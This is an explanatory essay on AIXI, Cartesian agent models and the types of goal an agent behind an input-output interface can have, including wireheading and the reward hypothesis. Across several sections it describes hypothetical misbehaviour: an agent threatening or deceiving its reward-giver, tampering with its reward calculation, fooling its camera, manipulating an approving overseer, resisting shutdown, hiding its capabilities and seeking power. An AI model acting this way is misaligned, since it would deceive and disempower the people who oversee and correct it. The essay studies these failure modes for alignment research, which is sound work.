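# Goals Across Cartesian Boundaries: What an Agent Behind an Input-Output Interface Can Be Made to Care About

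## An agent behind an interface: the background

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most formal models separate the agent from everything else, which they call the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, and the two interact in no other way. Researchers call this separation a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who took mind and body to be separate substances that affect each other. The boundary makes the mathematics of rational choice much easier, but it also creates a puzzle about goals, because the people who build an agent usually want it to change something in the environment, while the agent itself handles only observations and actions.

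The best-studied agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* by combining decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Nobody could run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence and acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and today's AI practice. The gap matters less for a question about goals, because every part of AIXI is explicit. We can identify exactly where the goal enters and work out what an agent with unlimited computation would do with it.

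### Histories and hidden states

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) divides the interaction into numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$. The record so far, $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots$, is the history. A policy is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history, and an environment is a rule that supplies the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Either rule may depend on any part of the history. The history grows with every cycle, so the agent never faces exactly the same situation twice.

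When both rules are computable, Hutter pictures them as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes observations on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read or write. The contents of the environment's work tape are its hidden state. In a card game, for instance, the order of the undealt deck is hidden state because it determines what the player will see but is revealed only one card at a time.

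Two programs can store quite different data on their work tapes and still return the same observations for every sequence of actions. An agent behind the interface could not tell them apart, however long it experimented.

### Beliefs about the environment

The agent does not know which program it is dealing with. It therefore starts with a prior, a weight $w(q)$ for every candidate program $q$. After each observation it discards the programs that would have produced something else, and the survivors keep their relative weights. The probability of the next observation is then the share of surviving weight that predicts it:

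$$P(o_k \mid \text{history}, a_k) = \frac{\text{total weight of programs that fit the history and then output } o_k}{\text{total weight of programs that fit the history}}$$

This is ordinary Bayesian updating for the case where each hypothesis makes definite predictions. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because each behaves like a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

AIXI's prior gives each program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. This is the chance of writing out $q$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. Hutter traces this approach to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

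A toy example with invented program lengths shows how the updating works. An agent can press a switch or leave it alone, and it sees a lamp that is lit or dark. There are three candidate programs. The first always keeps the lamp dark and takes 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8. The second lights the lamp whenever the agent presses the switch and takes 4 bits, so its weight is 1/16. The third behaves like the second for a hundred cycles and then keeps the lamp dark for good. It takes 6 bits, so its weight is 1/64. Before any evidence, the always-dark program holds 8/13 of the belief. If the agent presses the switch and the lamp lights, that program is ruled out. The 4-bit program then holds 4/5 of the belief and the 6-bit program 1/5, because shorter programs start with more weight. Nothing the agent does before cycle 101 can change those numbers, since the two programs agree until then.

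AIXI does this with every program that a universal Turing machine can run. Some of those programs stop returning observations, so the mixture is a semimeasure, a probability-like function whose total may be less than one. Hutter reports that if the true environment is computable, the mixture's predictions still converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually unfolds.

### From beliefs to actions

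A utility function gives each possible outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes the action. A rational agent in this tradition picks the action with the highest expected utility. AIXI's utility is based on reward, a number that arrives as part of each observation, and $r(o_k)$ denotes the reward in $o_k$. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. An agent that cared only about the next reward would play chess very badly, so AIXI's utility is the sum of the rewards over all cycles up to a final cycle $m$.

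Planning over many cycles brings in a complication, because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the earlier observations. Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups, each with probability one half. In the first cycle the agent may lift the left cup or wait; in the second it makes its only guess. If it had to fix both actions in advance, it would be right half the time whatever it did. If it may look first and then decide, it is always right. A correct calculation therefore has to alternate, taking a maximum wherever the agent chooses and an average wherever the environment replies:

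$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid h, a)\,\big[\, r(o) + V(h\,a\,o) \,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $V(h)$ is the best expected reward still to come, and $V$ is zero once cycle $m$ is over. The cups example also shows why AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity. Looking is worthwhile whenever the information will lead to enough reward later, and the formula already counts that reward.

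Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line. With the reward folded into the observation, it reads:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \big[\, r(o_k) + \cdots + r(o_m) \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over programs. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, and $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is what program $q$ outputs when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The sum collects the weight of every program that would answer those actions with exactly the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$. The actual past is part of both sequences, so a program that conflicts with it contributes nothing. This is the updating step.
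- The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last. This is the goal.
- The alternating maxima and sums are the planning step from the cup example, written out for every remaining cycle.
- The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action that starts the best plan. AIXI takes it, receives a real observation and repeats the calculation with a history one cycle longer.

The weights in this formula do not add up to one, but this doesn't matter, because dividing them all by a constant would not change which action scores highest.

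AIXI is optimal only in the sense that, as Genewein and colleagues put it, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this prior. It can still fail in particular environments. Hutter gave an example in 2003 with two possible worlds. In one, taking action 1 first leads to maximal reward forever, and taking action 0 first leads to none. The effects are swapped in the other, so any first action forfeits all reward in one of the two worlds.

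AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter's 2012 overview calls it limit-computable, meaning that some procedure eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), however, argue in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the problem may be harder than that unless one tolerates small errors in the values. Much weaker computable approximations exist, and one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

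### Why the model is Cartesian

Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" because it treats its own policy as something that no event in the environment can overwrite. In AIXI's formula, a program $q$ only outputs observations, and the later maxima stay in place whatever $q$ is. AIXI therefore always plans as if it will still be there at cycle $m$, choosing the best action. It can predict that a falling beam will make the camera image go black, but it cannot represent the beam smashing the computer that chooses its actions.

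A second reason is that AIXI is not computable, while every environment it considers is a computable program. None of these environments therefore contains AIXI's own computation, and Genewein and colleagues conclude that AIXI cannot consider itself a part of any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same problem arises if the world may contain a second AIXI. The true environment then falls outside the set that the first one considers, and the theorems about its learning no longer apply.

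A computable approximation of AIXI would only partly avoid the problem. Anja Heinisch, in a LessWrong post on giving AIXI a utility function in place of reward, notes that any version that actually ran would have to be computable. But an AIXI that accurately simulates an AIXI that simulates an AIXI, and so on, hardly looks feasible. And if the approximation keeps the form of the formula, its actions still enter the world model from outside.

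*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game, and AIXI is a good theory of an agent like him.

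Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can damage or alter her, and she can alter herself. Choosing is also harder to define for her, since her action is itself a fact about her environment. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take some action, that action has probability zero, and the usual formula for its expected utility divides zero by zero. Alexei does not have this problem, because he can always ask what another button would do.

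Every real agent, human or machine, is in Emmy's position. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes this point about artificial agents, which are contained in and computed by their environment. Theorists have kept using Alexei's dualistic model anyway, for a practical reason. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on AIXI-like agents, states that real agents are embedded but uses only the dualistic model, because decision-making in the embedded model was still underdeveloped. Work on embedded models has continued since. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), for example, defines the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, and there are now several embedded versions of AIXI.

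### The goal and the world beyond the interface

In AIXI's formula, the goal appears only in the square bracket, as reward numbers that the agent reads off its own observations. Heinisch compares these rewards to bars on a screen. AIXI will use any means to raise the bars, but it cannot connect them to any pattern in the environment. If Bob gives out reward by pressing a button, AIXI does not care what he wanted when he pressed it. Threatening, deceiving or replacing Bob would serve AIXI equally well if it raised the reward.

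Hutter warned in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward. He also thought that AIXI would probably not hack directly into its reward signal, since doing so was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He gave no proof of this, and it depends heavily on whether tampering shortens the agent's life.

The bracket need not hold rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward sum with a utility function that assigns a number to each possible history, partly because people who want to align an AI system with human purposes may want to specify its goal themselves. This allows many more goals, but a history is still a list of actions and observations. Designers seldom care about such lists for their own sake, but about things in the world such as patients,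 bridges and floors. The question is then what can go in the bracket of an agent that interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs, and whether any of it will make the agent care about the world itself.

A cleaning robot is an example of an agent behind an input-output interface. Its designers want it to keep a room clean. Its observations are camera images, and its actions are commands to its wheels and arm. The dust under the sofa and the stain by the door are part of the environment's hidden state, which the robot learns about only through those images.

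The robot could sweep and mop until the images show a clean room, or it could tape a photograph of a clean room over the lens. Both can produce the same stream of images, but taping up the photograph takes much less work. The photograph is a simple version of what theorists call a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

The robot can know that the room is filthy and still have a goal that gives it no reason to clean. Its history includes the command to pick up the tape, and a decent world model will predict that a dirty floor stays dirty after someone covers a camera.

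## Four things a goal can be about

The cleaning robot's designers care about the floor, but they could instead write its goal in terms of the camera images, the robot's own record of which rooms are clean, or the movements of its arm. The forum post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) sorts goals into four types by what they are about and describes how an agent of each type would behave. In *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work*, MacDermott (2023) did not find the post groundbreaking but found it "weirdly clarifying". When people talk about a utility function, he now usually notes what they assume it takes as input.

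### The Cartesian world model

Xu and Hubinger start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state of its environment. They remove the reward and add internal states on the agent's side of the boundary. The resulting model has four functions linking four kinds of object: environment states $E$, observations $O$, internal states $I$ and actions $A$.

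| Function | What it does | In the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| observe | Gives an observation for each environment state and action | Which image the camera returns when the room is in a certain condition |
| orient | Combines a new observation with the old internal state to give a new internal state | How an image changes the robot's record of the room |
| decide | Gives an action for each internal state | Which command the robot sends next |
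| execute | Gives the next environment state for each state and action | What happens to the dust when the arm moves |

In each cycle, the agent, in internal state $i$, takes the action $a = \text{decide}(i)$. The environment then moves from state $e$ to a new state $e'$ according to $\text{execute}(e, a)$. The agent receives an observation $o$ from $\text{observe}(e', a)$, and $\text{orient}(o, i)$ gives its next internal state. Every function except $\text{decide}$ may involve chance. A Cartesian world model consists of the sets of internal states, actions, environment states and observations, together with the functions $\text{execute}$, $\text{observe}$ and $\text{orient}$. It doesn't include $\text{decide}$, which the agent has to work out for itself.

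Any POMDP fits this scheme, with probability distributions over environment states as the internal states and Bayesian updating as orient. The reverse doesn't quite hold, because an optimal POMDP agent needs infinitely many internal states, one for each possible belief, while a Cartesian world model can have a finite number. Xu and Hubinger regard this as a technicality. AIXI also fits if we treat the history as its internal state and the contents of the environment's work tape as the environment state.

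### A goal of each type

In this model a utility function scores each time step, and the agent maximises the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} U(x_t, t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is what the goal is about at step $t$, which may be the environment state, the observation, the internal state, the action or some combination of these. If $U$ is zero for every step after the present one, the agent is myopic, meaning it ignores everything that happens later.

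The post's main example of an environment-based goal is a paperclip maximiser that can interact with the world only through a computer. Its environment states are all the ways the universe could be. Its observations are all the pictures a 1080-by-1920 monitor can show, and its actions are key presses and mouse movements. The utility of a state is the number of paperclips in it. The agent needs the screen for information, but a fake inventory report there would not increase its utility.

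The virtual-reality bot has an observation-based goal. It wants to build itself a perfect virtual environment and does not care what happens outside as long as the images keep coming. Xu and Hubinger place in the same group game-playing agents that value seeing the score and people who would enter the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes. AIXI also belongs here, because its reward arrives as part of the observation.

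Happiness bot cares only about being happy, which is an internal state. The outside world matters to it only as a means to that state. Twitch-bot cares only about an action, twitching. It has no sensors or memory, can either twitch or not, and gets one point for twitching now. Its best policy is to twitch every time, whatever this does to the world.

The cleaning robot could have any of these goals. If its utility depends on the amount of dust in the room, taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens doesn't help. If its utility depends on how clean its images look, the photograph works very well. If it values a memory entry that lists the room as clean, the photograph works if orient fills in that entry from the latest image, but not if orient also keeps track of the tape. If it values mopping movements, it will keep mopping even when the floor is clean.

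Many goals mix these types. A utilitarian who also refuses to lie values both environment states and actions. A question-answering system values different answers to different questions, so its utility depends on both an internal state (the question as it has understood it) and an action. Xu and Hubinger also use the scheme to describe weakness of will, in which a person pursues outcomes in some mental states and acts out of habit in others.

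The formula scores each step separately, so it can express fewer goals than a utility function over whole histories. The post's other action-based example, ditto bot, has the goal of repeating what it did before. Scores for single actions can't express a general preference for repetition. The agent would need an internal state that records its last action, and a goal that refers to that state as well as to the current action.

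### Goals about the decision function itself

Xu and Hubinger also describe structural goals, which concern the four functions rather than the objects they connect. In their model, the agent controls only the decide function, so a goal about observe, orient or execute would give every option the same score. Decide is therefore the only useful target for a structural goal.

An agent with such a goal compares whole decision functions. It adds each candidate to its world model $C$, scores the result, and then does what the best candidate prescribes:

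$$\text{decide}^* = \arg\max_{\text{decide}}\, U(C + \text{decide}), \qquad a = \text{decide}^*(i)$$

Suppose a human overseer rates an AI system. If the system chooses whichever action will earn the highest approval, it has a reason to influence the overseer, for example by persuading her that it is conscious and deserves a reward. A system with a structural goal would instead adopt the decision function that earns her highest approval. This avoids part of the problem, because she would presumably reject a function that openly manipulated her, but she might still approve one that only looks safe.

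A commenter on the post pointed out that we should expect more manipulation from the ordinary version when its actions are larger. A long speech can include a plea for sympathy, which wouldn't fit in a single word. But an overseer who approves one word at a time has to foresee where each sentence is going. Both versions cause trouble if the agent plans far ahead. An agent that maximises total approval over time will avoid being shut down because it would lose future approval, and Xu and Hubinger expect the same from a structural agent unless its chosen decision function is myopic.

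Structural goals also have their own difficulty, called the input distribution problem. An agent's goal might be to match some target function, such as the answers a thoughtful human would give. It won't match the target perfectly on every input, so its score has to weight the inputs, and a natural weight is how often people ask each question. But what people ask depends on what they think the system can do.

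An invented example shows why this matters. An agent matches the target on every easy question and on 60% of the hard ones. If people know it can handle hard questions, then half the questions they ask are hard, and it matches the target 80% of the time. If it gives good answers only to easy questions, then people stop asking hard ones, and it matches the target 100% of the time. The agent therefore has an incentive to hide what it can do. Xu and Hubinger think this incentive arises only if the agent believes that its choice of decision function also determines what its other instances do.

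They hoped to avoid the problem with conditional goals, which map one thing to a utility function over another. A value learner, for instance, watches a person and infers what she wants, so each set of observations gives it a utility function over environment states. Another example, imprinting-bot, tries to imitate the first thing it sees. A conditional agent finds the single most probable value of whatever its goal depends on, adopts the matching utility function, and does not reconsider it. This reduces its incentive to influence the input but does not remove it, because the agent's own behaviour may still affect which value is most probable. Xu and Hubinger also say they are confused about what the conditional form adds, since a function that takes an internal state and returns a utility function over actions is mathematically the same as a utility function over pairs of internal states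 and actions.

### Why behaviour rarely reveals the type

Every structural goal of this kind has an ordinary counterpart that leads to identical behaviour. Suppose a structural agent has settled on $\text{decide}^*$. Define a utility function over internal states and actions as follows:

$$U(i, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \text{decide}^*(i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A myopic agent that maximises this function makes the same choice as the structural agent in every internal state, but for a different reason. The same construction works for any agent, wherever its behaviour came from. If we list what the agent does in each internal state and award one point for doing it, we can describe the agent as a perfect maximiser of a goal about internal states and actions.

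Xu and Hubinger apply the idea to Alice, who cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. Her refusal doesn't prove that she wants more than pleasant observations, because she would also refuse if she cared only about observations and intensely disliked the observation of entering the simulation. She declines drugs that would make her happy, but she would do the same if she cared only about her internal states and hated the state of having decided to take drugs. She would die to save someone she loves, as she would if she put an immense value on the act of saving them when she believes they are in danger.

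However, the observation-based account works only because Alice can see herself entering the simulation. Suppose she could press a button that harmed strangers without ever affecting what she observed. An agent that valued only observations would be indifferent to the button, but Alice would not press it. A history-based goal avoids this problem because the history records whether she pressed the button. Xu and Hubinger say only that the translation works under "reasonable assumptions", and are not sure exactly what those assumptions are.

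McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe a system by its policy and attribute to it an imagined environment, which includes a success signal the system can't see, and the goal of making success occur at least once. They show that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some environment of this kind. To construct one, we suppose the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. Usually many other environments would also work, some of them very different. The observer can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal, which makes the theorem easier to satisfy than the argument about Alice.

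If two goals led to the same choices in every possible situation, we would have no practical reason to care which one Alice had. But we never see every situation. A cleaning robot that has not yet discovered tape will mop the floor whether it values the floor or the images. Xu and Hubinger point out that any agent that doesn't know it can fool its sensors will behave the same whether its goal is observation-based or environment-based. The difference appears only when the agent learns that it can fool them, and by then it may be too late to change the goal.

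Knowing the goal would not be enough to predict such an agent either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is the best average outcome, and it has learned exactly how patients do on each treatment. It then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The paper gives two causal models that agree on everything the AI has seen so far. In one, the new patients average 0.2 on treatment 0 and 0.8 on treatment 1. In the other, they average 0.8 and 0.4. An observer who knew the AI's goal and had watched all its past decisions still could not tell which treatment it would pick. The paper also shows that past behaviour sometimes rules out some of the options, but here it rules out neither treatment.

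### When behaviour does rule something out

Some behaviour rules out some types of goal. In one of Xu and Hubinger's examples, the whole environment is a single switch, and the agent can either flip it or do nothing. An agent that preferred the switch in one position would stop flipping it once it was there, so an agent that flips the switch forever can't have a purely environment-based goal. They also argue that an agent that ever takes two different actions can't have a purely action-based goal.

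A commenter objected that a utility function equal to zero everywhere makes every action optimal, including endless flipping, so no observed sequence of actions can rule this function out for any type of goal. The commenter added that we could begin to exclude goals if we knew all of the agent's optimal policies, rather than just the one sequence of actions it followed.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a similar case, a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese.

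The reply to the commenter conceded the point and proposed an extra assumption that no two sequences of events have exactly the same utility. This seems plausible for a complicated goal over a simple domain, such as detailed preferences over a few actions. It seems less plausible for a simple goal over states of the whole world, because a paperclip maximiser, for example, is indifferent between any two worlds with the same number of paperclips.

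Even with that assumption, the switch example rules out an environment-based goal only if the agent's preferences about the switch stay fixed. The formula for total utility allows the value of a state to change with time, so a goal could favour "on" at even steps and "off" at odd ones. That goal would make constant flipping optimal, but it would still be only about the switch.

### Choosing the simplest description

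Xu and Hubinger respond to the problem of Alice by preferring the simplest account of her. They draw an analogy with nondeterministic and deterministic finite automata, two kinds of abstract computing machine. Any nondeterministic machine has a deterministic counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, but the counterpart usually needs exponentially more states. They suggest calling a machine nondeterministic if that is the simpler way to describe it. In the same way, Alice counts as environment-based because that account needs no special clauses about simulations and drugs.

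The test does not clearly settle what a thermostat's goal is about. We could say that it values a certain room temperature, but it responds only to the air right around its sensor. We could also say that it values a certain reading, or the internal state that the reading produces. These two descriptions are equally simple, because each reading goes with exactly one internal state. Finally, we could say that its goal is about internal states and actions, and that it values heating when the reading is low and cooling when it is high, but this description seems more strained.

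A more serious objection comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. They ask whether we can find the right one by choosing the combination that the shortest computer program can specify.

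They argue that we can't, because some absurd combinations of planner and reward are among the shortest. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards and produces the person's actual behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. The second uses the same construction that turned any agent into a maximiser of a goal about internal states and actions.

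Given any combination of planner and reward function that explains the behaviour, a short program can run the planner on the reward function and recover the behaviour, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. An absurd combination needs only a description of the behaviour and a few fixed instructions, which puts it very close to this minimum. A realistic account has to include more, such as which of the person's actions were mistakes. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner produces another rival, about as simple as the realistic account, in which the person wants the opposite of what we thought she wanted and is very bad at getting it. The result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the correct answer the shortest code, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to hold in any reasonable one.

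Alice is easier than the general case because Xu and Hubinger assume she is a competent maximiser, which removes the uncertainty about her planner. Simplicity might then favour the environment-based account, but only slightly. "Get one point for doing whatever someone who valued the world would do" is a goal about actions and internal states, and it is only a few words longer than the goal it copies. The gap looks much larger in the automata because simplicity there is measured by the number of states, not the length of the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about their goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. McGregor and colleagues also have no way yet to pick out the most natural of the goals and beliefs that fit a system, though they suspect that limits on memory and reasoning will help.

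### Looking inside the agent

Xu and Hubinger also reply that the type of a goal depends on whether the agent contains a world model and a utility function over some part of that model, which we can only find out by examining how the agent works inside.

Researchers have started to do this with language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They trained probes, small classifiers, to decode the grid from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified the contents of about 70% of the cells. It missed many walls, but its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. Of the model's moves that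 were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. Many of its errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Behaviour alone had been hard to interpret. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The model may have had some desire for keys or, as Arghal and colleagues conjecture, it may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

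The probes show that the model contains information about the goal's location, but not that it uses this information to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they intervened at every layer at once. They describe the causal link as an open problem. The experiment also can't separate an environment-based goal from an observation-based one, because the model sees the entire grid. Each state of the grid matches exactly one text map, so the goal of reaching the square and the goal of seeing the agent's symbol arrive there are achieved in exactly the same states. To tell them apart, researchers would have to let the model falsify the map.

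Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals can ever establish what its goal is. Different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a universal code for goals that we could read from any network's weights, but weaker evidence against probing the activity of a single network, which is what Arghal and colleagues did.

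Their other argument is harder to answer. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only that it is searching for something yellow. What the mouse is looking for then depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings, so we couldn't identify it by examining the mouse's brain alone. This is a particular problem for environment-based goals, which are about things on the far side of the boundary. We might examine the cleaning robot and find a variable that tracks dirt, but we would still have to ask whether the variable stands for dirt or for brown patches in the image.

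### Two kinds of wireheading

People often say an agent is wireheading when it gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to track. Xu and Hubinger argue that the word covers two different things. An agent that values its internal states will try to change them, for instance by putting wires in its brain, while one that values its observations will try to change those, for instance by building a virtual reality. An agent that values its own happiness might also use virtual reality if the right images made it happy. But an agent that values its observations would usually have no use for the wires, because they wouldn't improve what it sees.

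In both cases the agent is pursuing the goal it actually has. It looks like cheating only to someone who wanted it to have an environment-based goal. The virtual-reality bot would be just as puzzled by an agent that works hard to improve the real world. It's hard to say whether twitch-bot, which cares only about an action, is wireheading at all. Xu and Hubinger take this as a hint that the concept of wireheading is confused.

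The distinction still matters to a designer, because protecting a camera requires different safeguards from protecting a memory. It also exposes a gap in the Cartesian world model, where actions change only the environment and internal states change only when observations arrive. The model therefore can't represent an agent that changes its internal states directly by putting wires in its own brain. An agent that values observations still fits the model, because it only has to find something in the environment that controls what it sees.

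## Goals about what the agent observes

AIXI's goal is a sum of rewards, and each reward is a number inside an observation. Designers can write many other goals that use only what passes through the interface, by scoring the whole sequence of observations or the whole history of actions and observations.

| Goal | What the agent maximises | A version for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sum | $r(o_1) + \cdots + r(o_m)$ | One point each time a supervisor sends a reward |
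| Observation-based utility | $u(o_1, \ldots, o_m)$ | One point if the last hundred images all show a clean floor |
| History-based utility | $u(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m)$ | The same, but nothing if the robot ever sent the command to pick up tape |

Each row includes the one above it as a special case. Adding up rewards is one way to score a sequence of observations, and a function of the observations is a function of the history that ignores the actions. The reverse isn't true, since a function of observations can't express the rule about tape unless the robot sees itself picking the tape up.

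*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argued that agents built to maximise reward would often pursue goals that conflict with ours. Dewey considered one alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, but preferred agents that learn their utility function. Despite its name, the observation-utility maximiser has a history-based goal, because its utility function depends on actions as well as observations. Heinisch gives AIXI a utility function of the same form. Setting that function equal to the sum of the rewards gives the original AIXI.

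The extra freedom has drawbacks. A supervisor can decide on rewards while the agent runs, but Heinisch's utility function has to be ready before the agent starts. Some history-based goals also have no optimal policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets credit only for the first time it takes a certain action, and the credit is $1 - 1/t$ if it does so at step $t$. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 10 earns 0.9. The agent should act at some point, but whichever step it picks, the next one would have been better. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility as closely as we like, and they show that an optimal policy then exists.

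### Can a reward express every goal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Richard Sutton, one of its founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. If he is right, rewards can express every goal that the wider forms can. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

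They start from preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Suppose these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They compare every pair of options and contain no cycles. They stay the same when we mix both options with an equal chance of some third one. And for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Then a utility function $u$ over histories represents the preferences, and turning it into a reward is easy. After each step, pay the agent the change in utility:

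$$r_k = u(h_k) - u(h_{k-1})$$

Here $h_k$ is the history after step $k$. If the empty history has utility zero, the rewards add up to the utility of the final history, so every history-based goal that satisfies the axioms can be written as a sum of rewards.

However, calculating this reward may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy a fifth axiom as well, and they formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The fifth axiom forces utility to take the form

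$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is a single step, $h$ is everything that comes after it, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1.

Many ordinary goals don't have this form. Suppose an agent presses a red or a blue button twice, and the goal is to press two different ones. The better second press is the color the agent didn't press first. But in the formula, the first step can only shrink the value of what follows and add a constant to it. This can't change which second press is better, so no reward of the simple kind expresses this goal. The usual remedy is to give the agent an observation that records its first press.

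Other goals break one of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals with values that we can't compare or measure on a common scale.

These results concern which goals a reward could express, not what happens when the reward has to arrive through a channel that the agent can affect. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who sees more than the agent does and rewards it based on what she sees. The reward can then carry information about parts of the world that never appear in the agent's other observations, but only as long as the designer's view is accurate and her signal arrives intact.

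### Bob and his button

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, places the calculation of the reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's body. Their general rule is that whatever the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, which therefore includes the robot's motors and sensors. The reward calculation belongs there too because it defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Sutton and Barto's boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge", so the agent may still know exactly how its reward is calculated.

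Placing the calculation in the environment is a sensible way to set up a learning problem, but it doesn't by itself prevent tampering, because the agent's actions can influence the environment. Whether an agent can tamper with the calculation depends on the actual machinery, which a robot with an arm may well be able to reach.

In Heinisch's example, Bob rewards AIXI by pushing a button. Bob is also part of the environment, so AIXI can threaten or deceive him. If we replaced him with a box that computes the reward and displays it on a screen, the agent might reprogram the box or attack it in some other way. Heinisch thinks we probably wouldn't even blame the agent, because people try to game systems all the time. Wyeth and Hutter cite an argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose.

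Heinisch wants the agent to treat the screen as information about the things it should optimise, rather than treat the number on the screen as the goal. With a utility function over histories, a push from a terrified Bob is just another observation, and the designer can assign it no value. But the designer must then write a function that detects Bob's terror from a sequence of camera images. Heinisch acknowledges that recognising and describing the patterns we value is the "really hard question".

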